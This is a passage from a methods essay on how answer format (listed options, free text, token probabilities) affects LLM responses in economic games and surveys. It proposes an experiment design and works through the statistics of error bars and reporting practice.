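Plain restricted choice and classified free text performed more similarly than that conclusion suggests. Restricted choice was better at matching individuals, but free text was slightly ahead on the other three measures. On the Likert-type questions, free text also matched individuals better. The paper tests each method only against first-token probabilities, so small differences between these two methods may be noise. Neither format was clearly more accurate, so the results don't support a general rule in favour of open-ended answers.

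The methods that read token probabilities were the weakest. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, give a likely reason. In some tests of two 7-billion-parameter models, the option with the most probable first token differed from the model's written answer more than half the time. Some apparent failures of multiple choice may therefore come from reading token probabilities instead of the written answer.

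The two German surveys also allow a rough check on whether restricted choice beat free text because the models had memorised survey data. The models may have seen data from the 2017 election survey in training, but probably not from the 2025 one, which was too recent. If memorisation explained the advantage of restricted choice, that advantage should have been smaller for 2025. It was slightly larger, at 0.034 compared with 0.027 for 2017, on a scale from 0 to 1 for the match with individuals.

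This is weak evidence, because the two elections differ in other ways and the model may have seen the options in both conditions. Ahnert and colleagues generated new free text for each version of the option list, which suggests that the prompt already included the list. If so, the study compares ways of replying and can't show what happens when the options are removed.

The study measures how well models predict other people's answers. It does not show which format best reveals a model's own opinions, and Ahnert and colleagues say that their results may not extend to benchmarks or tests of alignment.

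### An experiment to separate the causes

A better test of Wang and colleagues' explanations would vary three things independently:

- The answer is open-ended, or the model picks from a list.
- The item is a published one, or a new one with the same rules and amounts.
- The prompt leaves the purpose unstated, or includes a sentence such as "This question measures generosity."

Together these make eight conditions, or cells. A new version of the dictator game might describe a gardener who has 100 tulip bulbs and decides how many to leave for the next tenant. The answers are numbers, so they don't need a grader. The final question should have the same wording in both formats, and half of the lists should run from high to low.

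Each explanation then predicts something different about the format gap, the difference between listed and open-ended answers:

| Possible cause of the gap | Published and new items | When the prompt states the purpose | After rounding open-ended answers to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options call up memorised material | Larger gap on published items | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Options reveal the purpose | Gap on both, if the list is equally revealing | Gap shrinks, because both formats now reveal it | Gap remains |
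| Options are coarse | Similar gap on both | Gap remains | Gap disappears |
| The model favours a position | Similar gap on both | Gap remains | Gap remains but changes when the list is reversed |

Rounding is a simple way to control for amounts missing from the list. If the list offers 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the researcher rounds each open-ended answer to the nearest option before comparing the formats, so 40 becomes 50. Provided the model would also have picked the nearest option, any remaining gap must come from something other than the missing amounts.

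That assumption can fail. For example, GPT-4o's minimum of 1 dollar in the ultimatum game could become either 0 or 5 on the list. Also rounding up and down, or adding the most common open-ended answers to the list, is therefore worthwhile. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* used a similar control on its single proposition, converting Likert ratings and probabilities to yes or no answers, and agreement between the formats still stayed low.

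The invented numbers below illustrate how the results might look. Each is the percentage of answers that give away at least half when the prompt does not state the purpose.

| Items | Open-ended, as given | Open-ended, rounded | Listed | Gap after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 32% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| New | 36% | 46% | 54% | 8 points |

Without rounding, the gaps would have been 28 and 18 points, so coarse options explain 8 points of the first and 10 of the second. The remaining gap is 12 points larger on published items than on new ones, a difference associated with familiarity.

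To see whether 12 points could be chance, we need the standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary if the researcher repeated the experiment. For a percentage near 50% based on 400 independent answers, it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. The 12-point result combines four such percentages, and their errors add up as squares:

√(2.5² + 2.5² + 2.5² + 2.5²) = 5 points

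The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 10 points, so the part tied to familiarity could plausibly be anything from 2 to 22 points. It is probably not zero, but the experiment can't estimate its size precisely.

### Reading the result

A published game's familiarity could produce the 12 points without recall, because a model may more easily recognise the game as an experiment and infer its purpose. If the 12 points remain when both formats state the purpose, recall becomes the better explanation. Inferred purpose becomes the better explanation if the 12 points disappear because the open-ended answers have moved towards the listed ones.

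The 8 points on new items are ambiguous too. Using a story that appears nowhere in the training data rules out memory of the item itself but little else, because the story may still look like a test. Like the dictator game, the gardener's problem has a fixed total, a single decision and an anonymous recipient. A model could recognise that pattern, or apply a habit it learned from similar questions.

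The comparison could also underestimate recall. If a model recalls the textbook answer to a published game in both formats, both answers change and there is no gap between formats. Recall would then show up as a difference between published and new items within each format. If models learned the games mainly from prose, the open-ended version might prompt recall better, so the gap could even be smaller on published items than on new ones.

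The purpose condition would probably need more data. Even if stating the purpose completely closed the 8-point gap on new items, the change would be indistinguishable from chance with 400 answers per cell, because it also combines four percentages and has a margin of about 10 points. With 1,600 answers per cell, the margin would fall to about 5 points.

### Why 400 answers may not be enough

The calculation assumes 400 independent answers, so a claim about items in general needs 400 different items. Asking 20 items 20 times each also gives 400 answers, but they aren't independent, because if one item is unusual, all 20 of its answers are unusual in the same way.

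Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. The standard error is

√((V + S / K) / n)

where n is the number of items and K is the number of answers to each. V measures how much the items' average answers differ from one another, and S measures how much repeated answers to the same item vary. More repeats reduce only the part that comes from S.

In one of Miller's examples, the items' averages are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes V 1/12 and S 1/6. With 400 items and one answer each, the standard error is 2.5 points, as before. With 20 items and 20 answers each, it is 6.8 points, and even unlimited repeats would only reduce it to 6.5. The margin on the 12-point result would grow from about 10 points to about 27, so the result would mean very little.

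A researcher who uses the same items in both formats can calculate the format gap for each item and average the gaps, so that differences between items matter less.

Repeated answers are still useful for a claim about a single question. Wang and colleagues ran each game 100 times, which is enough to measure the shift in each game fairly precisely. But the games involved only five decisions, too few to estimate how often the format would matter in other games.

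There may not be 400 distinct published games. The experiment could include moral dilemmas and survey questions, which are more plentiful, but it would then need a suitable outcome for each type and a test of whether the gap differs between types.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce the number of repeats, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the items differ more. An item that gets "yes" 60% of the time would get it every time at temperature 0. Miller does recommend reading next-token probabilities where possible, since this removes the random variation between repeats. However, Ahnert and colleagues' results suggest that these probabilities may measure something other than the answer the model would write.

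### What to report

Readers can judge a format effect only if they know the exact input to the model. A report should give the full prompts, including any system prompt, the instruction to choose and the earlier turns of the conversation. If there were options, it should also give their wording, labels and order, and whether the order varied. Phrases like "we asked the model to choose" leave out the details that most often change the answer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies that recommend ways to evaluate AI, found agreement that reporting is a weak point in the field.

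The report should also give the number of invalid answers for each format, counting refusals separately from formatting errors. Only four of the 12 earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed gave the proportion of invalid answers. A higher refusal rate in one format is itself a format effect, and it may be the largest one.

A study that uses free text should also report the grader's accuracy against human labels on the study's own replies, because a grader that works well on short factual answers may fail on political essays. It should give the false positive and false negative rates separately, since a single accuracy figure can't show whether the grader pushed the score up or down. The study should also report the number of different items next to the number of answers.

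Results in a second format are the most useful addition. *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, can run the same questions with restricted answers, token probabilities, or free text that a model then classifies, so the extra work is modest. If the results agree, the conclusion no longer depends on which of the two formats was used. If they disagree, the researcher can still report what the model did in each, for example that it usually gave half when it chose from five amounts and about a third when it named its own, but can't present either figure alone as the model's generosity.
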